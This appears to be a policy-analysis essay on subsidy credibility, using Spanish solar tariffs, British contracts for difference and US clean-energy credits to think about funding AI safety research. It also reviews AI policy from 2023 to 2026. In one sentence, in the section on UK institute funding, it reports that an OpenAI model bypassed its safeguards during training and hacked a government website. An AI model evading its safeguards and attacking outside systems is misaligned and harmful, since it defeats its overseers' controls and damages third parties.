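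## Where governments kept or broke multi-year subsidy promises

Germany kept its promise to people who had already installed solar panels, even as it cut feed-in tariffs for new installations. Spain made solar owners a similar promise in 2007 but began to withdraw it in 2010.

### Spanish solar: a promise in law

A Spanish decree that took effect in June 2007 guaranteed solar plant owners a fixed price for their electricity, adjusted for inflation, for as long as the plant ran. Officials aimed for a return of 5–9% a year, but Del Río and Mir-Artigues (2014) report in *A Cautionary Tale* that projects in the best places earned 10–15%. The decree had raised the tariff for medium-sized plants by 82%, investors found ways to claim that tariff for large ones, and panels kept getting cheaper.

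Investors believed the promise, and Spanish banks had lent about €15bn to solar projects by June 2010, according to pv magazine's *Spain to cut PV premiums* (2010). The state's payments to solar owners rose from €194m in 2007 to €2.6bn in 2009, when solar supplied 2.45% of the country's electricity. Because governments also held down household electricity prices, customers never paid the full cost of the system. The shortfall became a debt of more than €29bn by the end of 2012, about 3% of GDP.

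The government cut support for existing plants in stages. In 2010 it limited payments to 25 years, later extended to 28, and capped the hours per year it would pay for. In 2013 it replaced the scheme. *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025) describes the new terms, under which owners of existing plants receive a top-up that should give a standard plant of their type a return of 7.398%. The government can revise the terms every six years.

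Ministers could do this easily because the tariffs were set in a royal decree, which the cabinet can replace. The later cuts came mostly through decree-laws, which take effect before parliament votes on them. Spain's Supreme Court upheld the 2013–14 cuts with three of seven judges dissenting, according to PV Tech's *Spain Supreme Court rules 2013/14 solar FiT cuts were not retroactive*. Silván and Manzanedo (2025), in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, write that Spanish courts rejected virtually all claims against the cuts in full.

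Foreign investors could also take a government to international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty. They started more than 50 cases against Spain, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025). In one, a tribunal awarded the French fund Antin €101m for lost future income from two solar-thermal plants, in which it had bought a 45% stake in 2011. Spain calculated that between 2014 and 2020 one of the plants received €15m more than it would have under the old rules, and the other €11m less. Spain owed the money, however, and the award covered a 25-year plant life. Still, the dispute shows how hard it is to calculate what a broken subsidy promise costs investors, even when electricity output is metered.

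Spain has mostly not paid the awards. In March 2025 the Commission ruled that the Antin award was unlawful state aid, so paying it would break EU law (IISD's *EU State Aid Decision*). Specialist funds have bought many of the claims and pursue Spanish assets abroad. El Periódico's *Un fondo buitre embarga 840 millones a España y presiona al Gobierno* (2026) reported that Belgium had seized about €840m in air-traffic fees owed to a Spanish state company. Spain had settled only one award, for €32m. By October 2026 it had lost 13 cases in American courts, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). That month it won a case in Belgium and recovered €75.7m, as Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026) reported.

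In December 2025, Spain owed 27 investors a total of €2.29bn, including interest and legal costs, according to The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire*. The government had expected its 2010 measures to save €4.6bn over three years, half of it from solar, so the planned savings from that one early round of solar cuts were about as large as the total it owed 15 years later. Paying solar owners the 2009 rate for 25 years would have cost about €65bn. The treaty was too weak to make the cuts more expensive than keeping the promise, and it gave Spanish investors nothing.

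### What the broken promise did to investment

Breaking the promise also reduced later investment. *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (2021) compares EU countries that changed support for existing plants with countries that did not, from 2000 to 2017. Retroactive changes cut the rate of investment by about 45% for solar and 16% for onshore wind. Spain cut support during a severe debt crisis, and if other countries did too, the crises may have caused some of the fall.

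Investors who fear another cut also ask for higher returns. In *The impact of risks in renewable energy investments*, Noothout, de Jager and colleagues (2016) estimated the cost of capital (the average yearly return that lenders and owners together demand) for onshore wind in 2014. They first calculated it from financial data, such as government bond yields and share prices, then asked people in the industry to correct the result.

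| Country | Calculated cost of capital | After interviews | Support for wind farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 10.2% | 7.5–8.5% | No retroactive cuts |
| Spain | 8.1% | Up to about 10% | Retroactive cuts |
| Sweden | 6.7% | 7.4–9% | Tradable certificates with no fixed price |
| UK | 6.5% | About 6.5% | Moving from certificates to fixed-price contracts |

Portugal looked riskier than Spain in the financial data but safer in the interviews. Portuguese interviewees described a stable framework, while Spanish interviewees ranked policy design and sudden policy changes as their two greatest risks. There were only three or four interviews in each country, so the gaps are rough estimates. But a difference of two percentage points matters, because a wind farm that must repay its cost over 20 years needs about 15% more income each year if capital costs 10% instead of 8%.

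In Germany the cost of capital was only 3.5–4.5%, the lowest in the EU. Interviewees put this down partly to fierce competition between banks, but Noothout and colleagues also credit a renewable energy law that had long proved reliable. The German and Spanish promises were both in law. One difference was that German consumers covered the cost through a surcharge on their bills, whereas Spain let it build up as debt until ministers had to deal with it during a crisis.

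Spain's solar industry eventually recovered without state promises. PV Tech's *Subsidy u-turn could cost Spain €291m-plus in developer damages* describes how companies began selling their power through long-term private contracts. Safety research with no commercial value has no private buyers, so a government that lost developers' trust would find it harder to replace the work.

### Contracts for difference in Britain

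Under the Renewables Obligation, Britain used to support wind farms mainly with tradable certificates, and a wind farm's income rose and fell with the price of electricity. A contract for difference instead sets a "strike price", usually for 15 years. If the strike price is £60 and electricity sells for £40, a government-owned company pays the generator £20, and if electricity sells for £80, the generator pays back £20.

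PV Tech's *How will the UK CfD scheme fare* describes the UK's contract for difference (CfD) as a private-law contract that companies win at auction. Ministers cannot lower the price by amending a regulation, as Spain's ministers did. Parliament could still pass a law to override the contracts, but the government would risk claims for damages from generators and higher prices at later auctions.

Noothout and colleagues interviewed British investors during the change. The investors expected the contracts to make income steadier once a wind farm was running, so banks might lend a larger share of the cost. They also saw more risk before then, since a developer could spend years preparing a project and then fail to win a contract. Many hurried to get permits under the old scheme.

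One interviewee put the cost of capital at 4–5% for a highly regulated asset and about 6.5% for onshore wind. A fixed-price contract makes a wind farm more like a regulated asset, so as a rough guide, it could lower the farm's cost of capital by at most about two points. A two-point cut would reduce the yearly income the farm needs by about 15%.

The cost of offshore wind power fell by far more than that, from well over £100 per megawatt-hour to below £40 between 2015 and 2019, partly because capital became cheaper (Blyth et al., 2024, *Transition risk investment signals in a decarbonising electricity system*). If the contracts saved around 15%, most of the fall must have had other causes, such as larger turbines and competition at the auctions. The UK government's *Contracts for Difference Evaluation Phase 2* found that the contracts were good value compared with continuing the old scheme,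 but it had to model what the old scheme would have cost.

The energy crisis of 2022 tested the contracts. Electricity prices rose sharply, and from January 2023 the government taxed the exceptional revenues of many generators at 45%. It exempted electricity sold under contracts for difference, because those generators were already paying back revenue above their contract price. Generators on the older scheme kept their certificates but lost part of their extra revenue to the tax. The crisis did not show how a British government would act if it faced very large subsidy payments for years, as Spain did.

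The contracts also let the government benefit when costs fall, because each auction sets a new price for new projects while older ones keep theirs. The government overpays for early wind farms but can pay less for later ones. However, the contracts don't protect developers against increases in their own costs, and PV Tech reported a warning from the analysts Cornwall Insight that inflation and higher financing costs threatened the scheme.

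### Automatic tariff cuts in Spain

Spain also tried an automatic rule. Its 2007 decree set a solar target of 371 megawatts (MW), which investors reached almost immediately. Ministers published a draft of lower tariffs in September 2007, but the new terms did not take effect for another year. By then, capacity had risen to 3,116 MW, from 544 MW at the end of 2007.

Under the replacement rule, the government offered a fixed amount of capacity every quarter. If investors took up 75% or less, the next quarter's tariff stayed the same. If they took all of it, the tariff fell by 2.6%, or about 10% over a year. In the first round, the government accepted 392 projects and turned away 664 because the quota was full. New capacity averaged 27 MW a month under this rule, compared with 178 MW under the old decree. The quota accounts for much of that drop because it would have limited building at any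 tariff.

The automatic tariff cuts worked as planned, but in 2010 ministers ordered an extra reduction on top of them. Dividing the extra reduction out of the figures that del Río and Mir-Artigues give shows how much each kind of cut contributed.

| New solar plants | Tariff at the start (cents per kWh) | Spring 2011, automatic cuts only | Spring 2011, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small roofs | 34.0 | 30.4 | 28.9 |
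| Larger roofs | 32.0 | 27.2 | 20.4 |
| On the ground | 32.0 | 24.5 | 13.5 |

The rule had cut the tariff for ground-mounted plants by 24%, and ministers then cut the remainder by 45%. The rule could lower tariffs by only about 10% a year, and panel prices were presumably falling faster. Ministers could also override it as easily as they had made it. In 2013 they moved plants built under the rule to the new terms too, so building under it gave owners no extra protection.

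### When keeping the schedule costs too much

A government that never adjusts its schedule can waste a great deal of money and may lose votes as a result. De Groote, Gautier and Verboven (2024), in *The political economy of financing climate policy*, studied Belgian solar subsidies that far exceeded their benefit to society. Governing parties lost votes in municipalities where many people had installed panels, mainly because people without panels turned against them. New taxes on panel owners funded part of the subsidies.

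Sweden let the market adjust the subsidy. Its certificates paid every wind farm the same amount per unit of electricity. When turbines became cheaper, newer wind farms could cover their costs at lower prices, while older ones still had high costs. Swedish consumers benefited from the falling prices, but interviewees told Noothout and colleagues that the system gave no one a reason to invest early in risky technology. A safety subsidy designed this way would have the same problem, because the first developer to try an expensive method would earn no more than those that copied it later.

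Advance notice can also do harm, as the Spanish rush of 2008 showed. *Green technology investment* (2025) uses a model to compare announced and unannounced ends to a subsidy. For a middle range of subsidy levels, society does better if the government ends the subsidy without warning, especially when technological progress is harder to predict. But a government can surprise investors only a few times before they come to expect it. If the 45% fall in solar investment after retroactive cuts is a fair guide, surprises that affect existing projects greatly reduce investment. Surprises that affect only future projects should do less harm.

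### American clean-energy credits and the 2025 law

America's 2022 climate law created tax credits for new clean power plants. The credits were due to start shrinking after 2032 or once emissions from electricity had fallen to a quarter of their 2022 level, whichever came later. Congress dropped this emissions-based schedule for wind and solar within three years.

The 2025 law ended the credits for new wind and solar farms but protected many projects already in development. A wind or solar farm still qualifies if construction begins by 4 July 2026 or if it enters service by the end of 2027. Turbines that were already earning a credit on each unit of electricity will keep earning it for the full ten years. Nuclear, geothermal and storage projects kept roughly their original timetable.

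The protection for projects that had begun construction depended on what counted as beginning. In August 2025 the US Treasury stopped letting companies meet this test by spending 5% of a project's cost, except for small solar projects, so most now have to do physical work. Companies that had spent the 5% before 2 September still qualified. Similarly, electric car buyers who had signed a contract and made a payment by 30 September 2025 could still claim the credit on a car that arrived later.

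Companies that made wind-turbine parts did worse. They had expected a credit on every part they sold, shrinking from 2030 and ending after 2032. The new law ends it after 2027, even for factories already built in reliance on the original schedule. Congress protected people who had started projects that earned a credit for the project as a whole, but not companies that depended on a payment for each year's output.

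Congress could make these changes with a simple majority in each house because budget bills avoid the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold. The political consequences were modest. A group of House Republicans with clean-energy projects in their districts asked their leaders to spare the credits, but in May 2025 the House passed a harsher bill that would have given most projects only 60 days after enactment to begin construction. The Senate extended this to a year, so a company planning a wind farm that spring could not have known how much protection it would get.

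Companies that begin building to meet the deadline are betting that Congress will let them keep the credit for another ten years. They have some reason to expect this, since Congress has let the wind credit lapse several times without taking it away from turbines already running. But starting construction costs little, so a rush to start is weak evidence of how much companies trust Congress.

### Using the devices for safety work

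Spain broke its promise to solar producers mainly because the subsidies cost far more than ministers had planned. The cost of a safety credit could grow just as quickly. If a large developer's safety spending rose as fast as Anthropic's computing costs did in the year to mid-2026, a credit on all spending that cost $200m in the first year would cost about $770m in the second. Legislators could prevent this by capping the total cost from the start, but developers would then hurry to claim before the money ran out. Wüstenhagen and Luethi (2012) surveyed 63 European solar developers and were able to put a price on policy risks such as uncertainty about an approaching cap.

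Spain's ministers also learned of the boom late, because regional offices were slow to pass on registrations. A government that relied on annual tax returns would learn even later, so developers would need to register claims for a safety credit in advance.

A contract for difference works because everyone can see the market price of electricity and a meter records how much each wind farm supplies. Safety research has neither, but a contract could still fix the amount of money and leave the content open. For example, a government could promise a developer $30m a year for three years, and every six months an independent panel could choose the experiments and tests. The panel could drop outdated research, but the government would save nothing, so it would have no budgetary reason to call research outdated.

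The panel would need to check who did the work, since a developer could otherwise assign its weakest researchers. An auction would be less useful than it was for wind farms because only a few companies could bid and the lowest bid might come from the developer planning to do the least.

Spain's formula automatically cut the tariff when demand was high, on the assumption that the tariff was too generous. That was reasonable for a product that was getting cheaper. High demand for a safety credit might instead mean that developers were doing more safety research, or relabelling more of their other spending as safety research. Cutting the rate would be a poor response to more research and a weak response to relabelling.

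A formula would work better for the price of computing, which no single developer or minister sets. A government could pay for each hour on a standard chip and adjust the payment every quarter to the average cloud price. It would not overpay as chips became cheaper, and the developer would still know how much computing the subsidy would buy. The government would have to update the standard chip regularly and write the formula into a contract to stop ministers from making additional cuts.

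An AI safety team needs money every year, so it is more like a factory that makes turbine parts than a wind farm. A grandfathering law that protected only projects "begun" before a subsidy cut might leave the team with nothing. But safety methods go out of date too quickly to justify the 20 years of protection that Germany gave solar owners.

A rolling guarantee might suit safety teams better. Each year the government would commit funding for the next two years, so developers would always have two years' notice before the money ended. A new government could wind down the programme without breaking its predecessor's promise, and would spend at most two years' funding on research it no longer wanted. Developers would have time to finish experiments and find other work for their staff, but would probably choose shorter projects because longer ones would carry some risk of losing funding.

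## What has happened in AI policy since 2023

No government has offered frontier developers a rolling guarantee or any other multi-year payment for safety work. Since 2023 governments have mostly given them rules, deadlines and testing arrangements. These are an imperfect guide to subsidies, because companies usually gain from delays to their duties but lose from delays to payments. They are still useful evidence, because the same ministries and legislatures would have to keep to a subsidy schedule, and the same companies would have to decide whether to believe it.

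### Schedules kept, moved and dropped

| Government plan | Original terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Federal oversight of the most powerful models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Government testing of new models | The administration renamed it in June 2025, and testing continued |
| US export rule for chips and model weights, January 2025 | Compliance from May 2025 | The Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025 |
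| EU bans on some uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Kept |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Kept |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |
| US order on early access to models, June 2026 | Voluntary cooperation | Export controls on one developer ten days later |
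| UK AI Security Institute | £100m in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute | New name in early 2025, another £120m in October 2026 |

The European duties that matter most to frontier developers began on time. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU postponed other duties, which fall mostly on companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes. In the United States, the rules for frontier developers changed when a new president took office, and changed again later under that president.

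A government can reverse its AI policy without losing office. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing the idea about 18 months later. Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the French start-up Mistral raised €105m. A Mistral co-founder who had been a minister in Macron's government warned that high compliance costs could kill the company. The earlier calculation of when a government keeps paying omits this kind of risk because it counts only the government's chance of losing office.

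Governments also changed what they meant by safety. Britain's AI Safety Institute promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, but when it became the AI Security Institute, it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American action plan of July 2025 recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's guidance on AI risk. The tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would cover work on bias and fairness. An administration that disliked such work could narrow what the credit covers without changing the 25% rate.

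### Europe's postponed deadline

The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, when companies had less than nine months left to prepare. It acknowledged that officials were partly to blame, because the technical standards that companies needed were unfinished and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reports that the Commission then missed its February deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original timetable was practically impossible.

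Lobbying may also have played a part. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports that large American and European technology companies had pressed Brussels to ease the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, denied that the delay was a retreat. Both explanations fit the dates, but the missing standards would probably have forced some delay even without lobbying.

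The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the deadline by 16 months, appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. Until then, companies had to decide whether to prepare for a date that would probably move but legally had not. If preparing cost €10m, waiting 16 months saved a company about €1.2m at a 10% discount rate and kept it from building to standards that might still change. Companies that believed the schedule therefore paid more than those that doubted it. American companies made a similar bet in 2022, when they expected Congress to preserve their research deductions, and lost.

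Legislators could have adopted a state-contingent rule that started the duties a set time after the standards appeared, but they chose fixed dates. Legal 500 tells companies not to count on another extension, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) gives similar advice. Law firms earn fees from compliance work, but their warnings suggest that some clients were thinking of waiting. If the standards are late again, the case for a second postponement will be about as strong as the case for the first. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

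The delay also extends a form of grandfathering by 16 months. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 generally stays outside the high-risk rules until its maker significantly changes the design, while the same tool launched in January 2028 must comply from the start. Companies therefore have a reason to hurry products out before the deadline, much as German installers hurried to connect solar panels.

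### A voluntary order, then export controls

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 restored something like the oversight he had ended 17 months earlier (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). It tells security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can hack, then to design a framework through which developers can voluntarily submit unreleased models (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, 2026).

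Industry tried to change the terms of the executive order before Trump signed it. A draft from May gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump changed his mind, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. This is clear evidence that companies lobby when they expect a policy, but it is weak evidence on whether they change their safety work.

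The order's voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 12 June, before officials had put the framework in place, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

The legal basis for acting against Anthropic was weak, partly because of an earlier reversal. In 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded an export rule that contained the first American limits on exporting model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule would have created the legal category for controlling weights. Without that category, officials who wanted to act against Anthropic had to rely on a theory that fitted badly, according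 to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Dropping a schedule can therefore also make the next policy less predictable.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that same month that governments should be able to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that a "standardless export letter" was presumably not what Amodei had in mind. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), which considers the framework a licensing system in practice.

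Companies can plan for a known delay. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider adding up to 30 days to their release timetables. Anthropic lost only 19 days, but they came after launch, when customers were already using the models, so no release timetable would have allowed for them. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process an "almost vibes-based system". An essay for Just Security (2026) describes the administration as regulating through broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rulemaking. A developer would have good reason to discount a multi-year safety grant that depended on the same discretion, unless a statute or contract backed it.

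If developers had feared the order, they might have rushed to release their models before 2 June. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the signing, so that launch, at least, does not appear to have been rushed. The company had probably set the date long before.

### Money for the testing institutes

Britain announced the extra £120m for its AI Security Institute on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the incidents that preceded the announcement. In September, news emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. Governments settle budgets over weeks, so the PHP scare probably came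 too late to affect the sum, but the September incident may have done so.

In 2026 the British institute all but ruled out the promised second round of alignment grants, which outside researchers might have planned for, although its own budget grew that year.

If governments usually raise safety spending after an accident, developers will learn to expect it. A company that expects a more generous subsidy after the next incident has a reason to delay safety work until then, when it would be too late to prevent that incident. The British funding does not create this incentive because it goes to the institute rather than to developers.

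The American testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a weaker footing. Formerly the AI Safety Institute, it still had no permanent basis in law in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its work has changed relatively little since it was renamed, and it has completed more than 40 assessments of AI models, but its leadership has been less stable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to run the centre, then lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His experience gives other researchers a reason to hesitate before leaving a company for a public post.

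A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would write the centre into law. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would authorise $100m a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029 and block state laws aimed at the development of AI models until three years after enactment. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still decide each year how much to provide. The centre could also charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors it licensed, which would make it less dependent on that yearly decision.

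Developers would get relief from those state laws for three years, but the summary mentions no end to their new federal duties, which include publishing a safety framework and hiring a licensed auditor. They would have a strong reason to lobby for renewal of the relief around 2029, and Congress could demand something in return. The draft uses a longer term elsewhere, as it would extend a law on sharing cybersecurity information to 2035. The summary lists research prizes in areas including interpretability, but no tax credit for safety work.

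### What developers did with their own commitments

The leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and a former White House adviser told Kraus that the G7's code of conduct relied heavily on them. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies also signed a pledge to limit AI's risks to elections. Many published progress reports, but the pledge expired at the end of the year, and the 2025 conference brought no effort to replace it. This is consistent with a fall in political pressure, but also with the simpler explanation that many large countries had voted in 2024 and the pledge had served its purpose.

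Testing agreements lasted longer. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, and their partnerships continued after the revocation of Biden's order and the renaming of the centre. This is some evidence that developers don't stop cooperating as soon as official pressure eases. But government testing is presumably cheap for the developer, and a good result may reassure customers, so the same companies might treat expensive safety work differently.

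Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory reviews. Companies cannot negotiate such agreements in a day, but they may have known about the plan before journalists did. A company that expected compulsory testing had a reason to show that voluntary testing worked. New capabilities could explain the timing equally well. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the White House to consider reviews, and rivals building similar models may have wanted the government's help in checking them.

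Anthropic changed its own safety policy in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than one kind of expectation could have contributed:

- **Weaker regulation.** A promise to stop alone is cheaper if the company expects the law to stop its rivals soon. By February 2026 Washington had spent a year moving the other way.
- **Stricter regulation.** The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to comply with the frameworks they write, with fines of up to $1m a day. A company that expects such a law has a reason to promise less beforehand, just as a developer would report less safety work before a baseline year.

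Competition could also explain the change without any role for policy, since pausing puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when rivals are close. The dates fit both explanations. However, while Anthropic dropped a commitment that might have made it lose the race, it refused in the same period to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, even though this was losing it government business. In March the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

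The clearest case of a developer acting before a rule concerns exports. Anthropic decided to cut off companies with majority Chinese ownership a month before the Commerce Department issued a similar rule, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. It may have expected the rule, or it may have acted out of its own concern about China. Either way, a study that measured only changes made after the rule took effect would miss this one.

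### Rented computers and "pilot models"

American developers already have access to the ordinary research tax credit, which could subsidize safety research, and they are now testing how much computing it covers. The U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* counts wages, supplies and payments for "the right to use computers" in research.

The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* traces the computer rental wording to 1986, when computers were large and expensive and Congress wanted to help small businesses that could not buy them. A 1989 regulation added that someone else must own and operate the computer, that it must be off the company's premises, and that the company must not be its primary user. Officials have never revised the regulation or defined "primary user".

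That last condition is awkward for AI developers, which often reserve whole clusters of chips for months. If "primary" means more than half of the use, a developer can claim the credit for renting 40% of a cluster but not 60%. It could avoid the problem by renting just under half of each of several clusters and doing the same research.

OpenAI asked the Treasury in June 2026 to modernise the R&D credit rule. The law professor Andrew Leahey supports the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). He proposes that officials presume a company is buying a service if the provider owns and maintains the machines, keeps them on its own site and bears the risks of ownership. Officials could reject the claim if, for example, the customer would lose money when the hardware fell in value. The original rule was meant to stop companies from claiming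 a credit for renting their own computers back to themselves, and Leahey's test would still prevent that.

OpenAI expected to spend $50bn on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). At the effective rate of about 10% that the Congressional Research Service gives for the regular research credit, each $10bn that qualified would earn about $1bn, though a company without taxable profits would have to carry the credit forward. A safety credit that used the research credit's definitions would face the same dispute over reserved chips. Safety experiments on reserved chips might not qualify, while the same experiments on shared chips would.

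Meta, which owns many of its chips, claims the research credit another way. *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on securities filings and four people who knew the company's operations. Meta calls its AI data centres "pilot models", which lets it claim the chips inside them as research supplies. Its credit rose from $700m in 2023, before it began doing this, to $2bn in 2024 and $3.9bn in 2025. ITEP, a tax research group, estimates that the 2025 figure is about a sixth of the credit's apparent annual cost to the federal government.

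Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because Meta was spending much more on research. Meta says it is using incentives that Congress established decades ago, but staff in its finance department doubted that the IRS would accept the claims. Meta's reserve for disputed tax positions rose from $12.9bn to $18.74bn in two years, and the company lists the research credit first among its tax uncertainties. NDTV Profit's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $4 Billion Lab Experiment* reports that the IRS has challenged other companies that claimed the credit for proven, commercially available equipment.

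Meta's data-centre claims are the best direct evidence of how a leading AI company treats a loosely worded research subsidy. Arbel's argument that developers would not bother to game a modest safety credit may still be right, since Meta had billions of dollars at stake. The case casts more doubt on the hope that public scrutiny restrains large companies, because no news outlet reported the claims for about two years, even though the totals were in Meta's filings. EY, Meta's auditor, approved the approach and has since pitched it to other companies, so they may adopt Meta's reading of the rules. None of this involves anticipation of a policy change, because the credit itself had not changed.

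In October 2025 OpenAI urged the US government to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and parts of the electricity grid (The Business Times, *OpenAI asks US to expand chips tax credit to AI data centres*). A company that expects such a credit has a strong reason to delay spending until it arrives, but OpenAI had already committed to spending $1.4tn on data centres and chips. Some of those commitments may be flexible, but their timing suggests that competition mattered more than the chance of a subsidy. Developers might wait longer for a safety credit, because they lose fewer customers by falling behind on safety research than by delaying data centres.

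Recent tax changes have given companies more reason to expect retroactive relief. When Congress restored the full deduction for research in 2025, it also let companies deduct remaining costs from earlier years, either at once or over two years, according to Mondaq's *CAMT Guidance Catches Up To R&D Relief* (2026). The Treasury then kept the corporate minimum tax from reducing the benefit of those deductions. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Gets $8 Billion Boost From Treasury Move on R&D Book Tax* reports that the Treasury's change alone gave Meta an $8bn benefit in one quarter. Companies had already done the research, so the money could not have encouraged more of it.

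### What firms and experts expected

No published survey appears to have asked companies whether they put off preparing for the EU's high-risk rules because they expected a delay. The law firms' warnings are indirect evidence at best, and a company that was late for other reasons would behave in the same way.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed specialists in European AI policy on broader questions in two rounds in 2024. Of the 203 invited, only 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second. They rated statements about future policy for likelihood and desirability, each on a five-point scale. One statement was that the EU would set up new ways for the public to take part, such as citizen panels.

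The experts tended to think that the policies they most wanted, including more public participation, were less likely to happen. They also agreed that whether European AI rules lasted would depend more on enforcement than on the wording of the law. The postponement two years later supports this second view, since the late standards and missing authorities were failures of implementation. But the panel was small, with only two people from industry in the first round and one in the second, so it provides almost no evidence of what developers expected.

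Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argued in March 2025 that the public was paying little attention to AI's dangers and that a "wake-up moment" was likely within one to three years, perhaps because of an accident, job losses or something nobody predicted. He thought this was likely enough for companies to be planning for it already. They would use the quiet period to make themselves hard to regulate by becoming important to the economy, working closely with armed forces, and using AI to speed up their own research, which would be a very large anticipation effect.

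Fox's forecast about the public has held up fairly well. The hacking incidents came about 18 months later, and in November 2026 more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. His claim about companies' motives is harder to check, because he infers it from incentives and cites no internal plans. A company that never thought about public opinion would also want more customers, defence contracts and faster research. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon counts against the theory, at least for that company, because a developer mainly trying to tie itself to the government would have accepted the military's terms.

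Fox proposed spending public money on safety research during the quiet period, when costly regulation was not politically feasible. He estimated that the world was spending less than $400m a year on alignment, and calculated that this would rise almost tenfold if the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes added 1% of their research budgets. He suggested tax credits for developers as one way to deliver the money. However, a subsidy that passed because few people were paying attention would not be seriously tested until more people were.

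Democrats will control both houses of the US Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Developers can reasonably expect more oversight, but they cannot yet predict its form. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel that would take over part of their work. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. If that approach prevails, developers would not get the broad three-year protection in the Great American AI Act draft.

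Some companies adjusted before the new members took their seats. The chip maker Nvidia announced stricter export checks, including a requirement that some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are, and looked for Democratic lobbyists before its chief executive testified in December. Nvidia was facing a scandal over smuggled chips and its chief executive's conduct, so it might have done the same under a Republican Congress.
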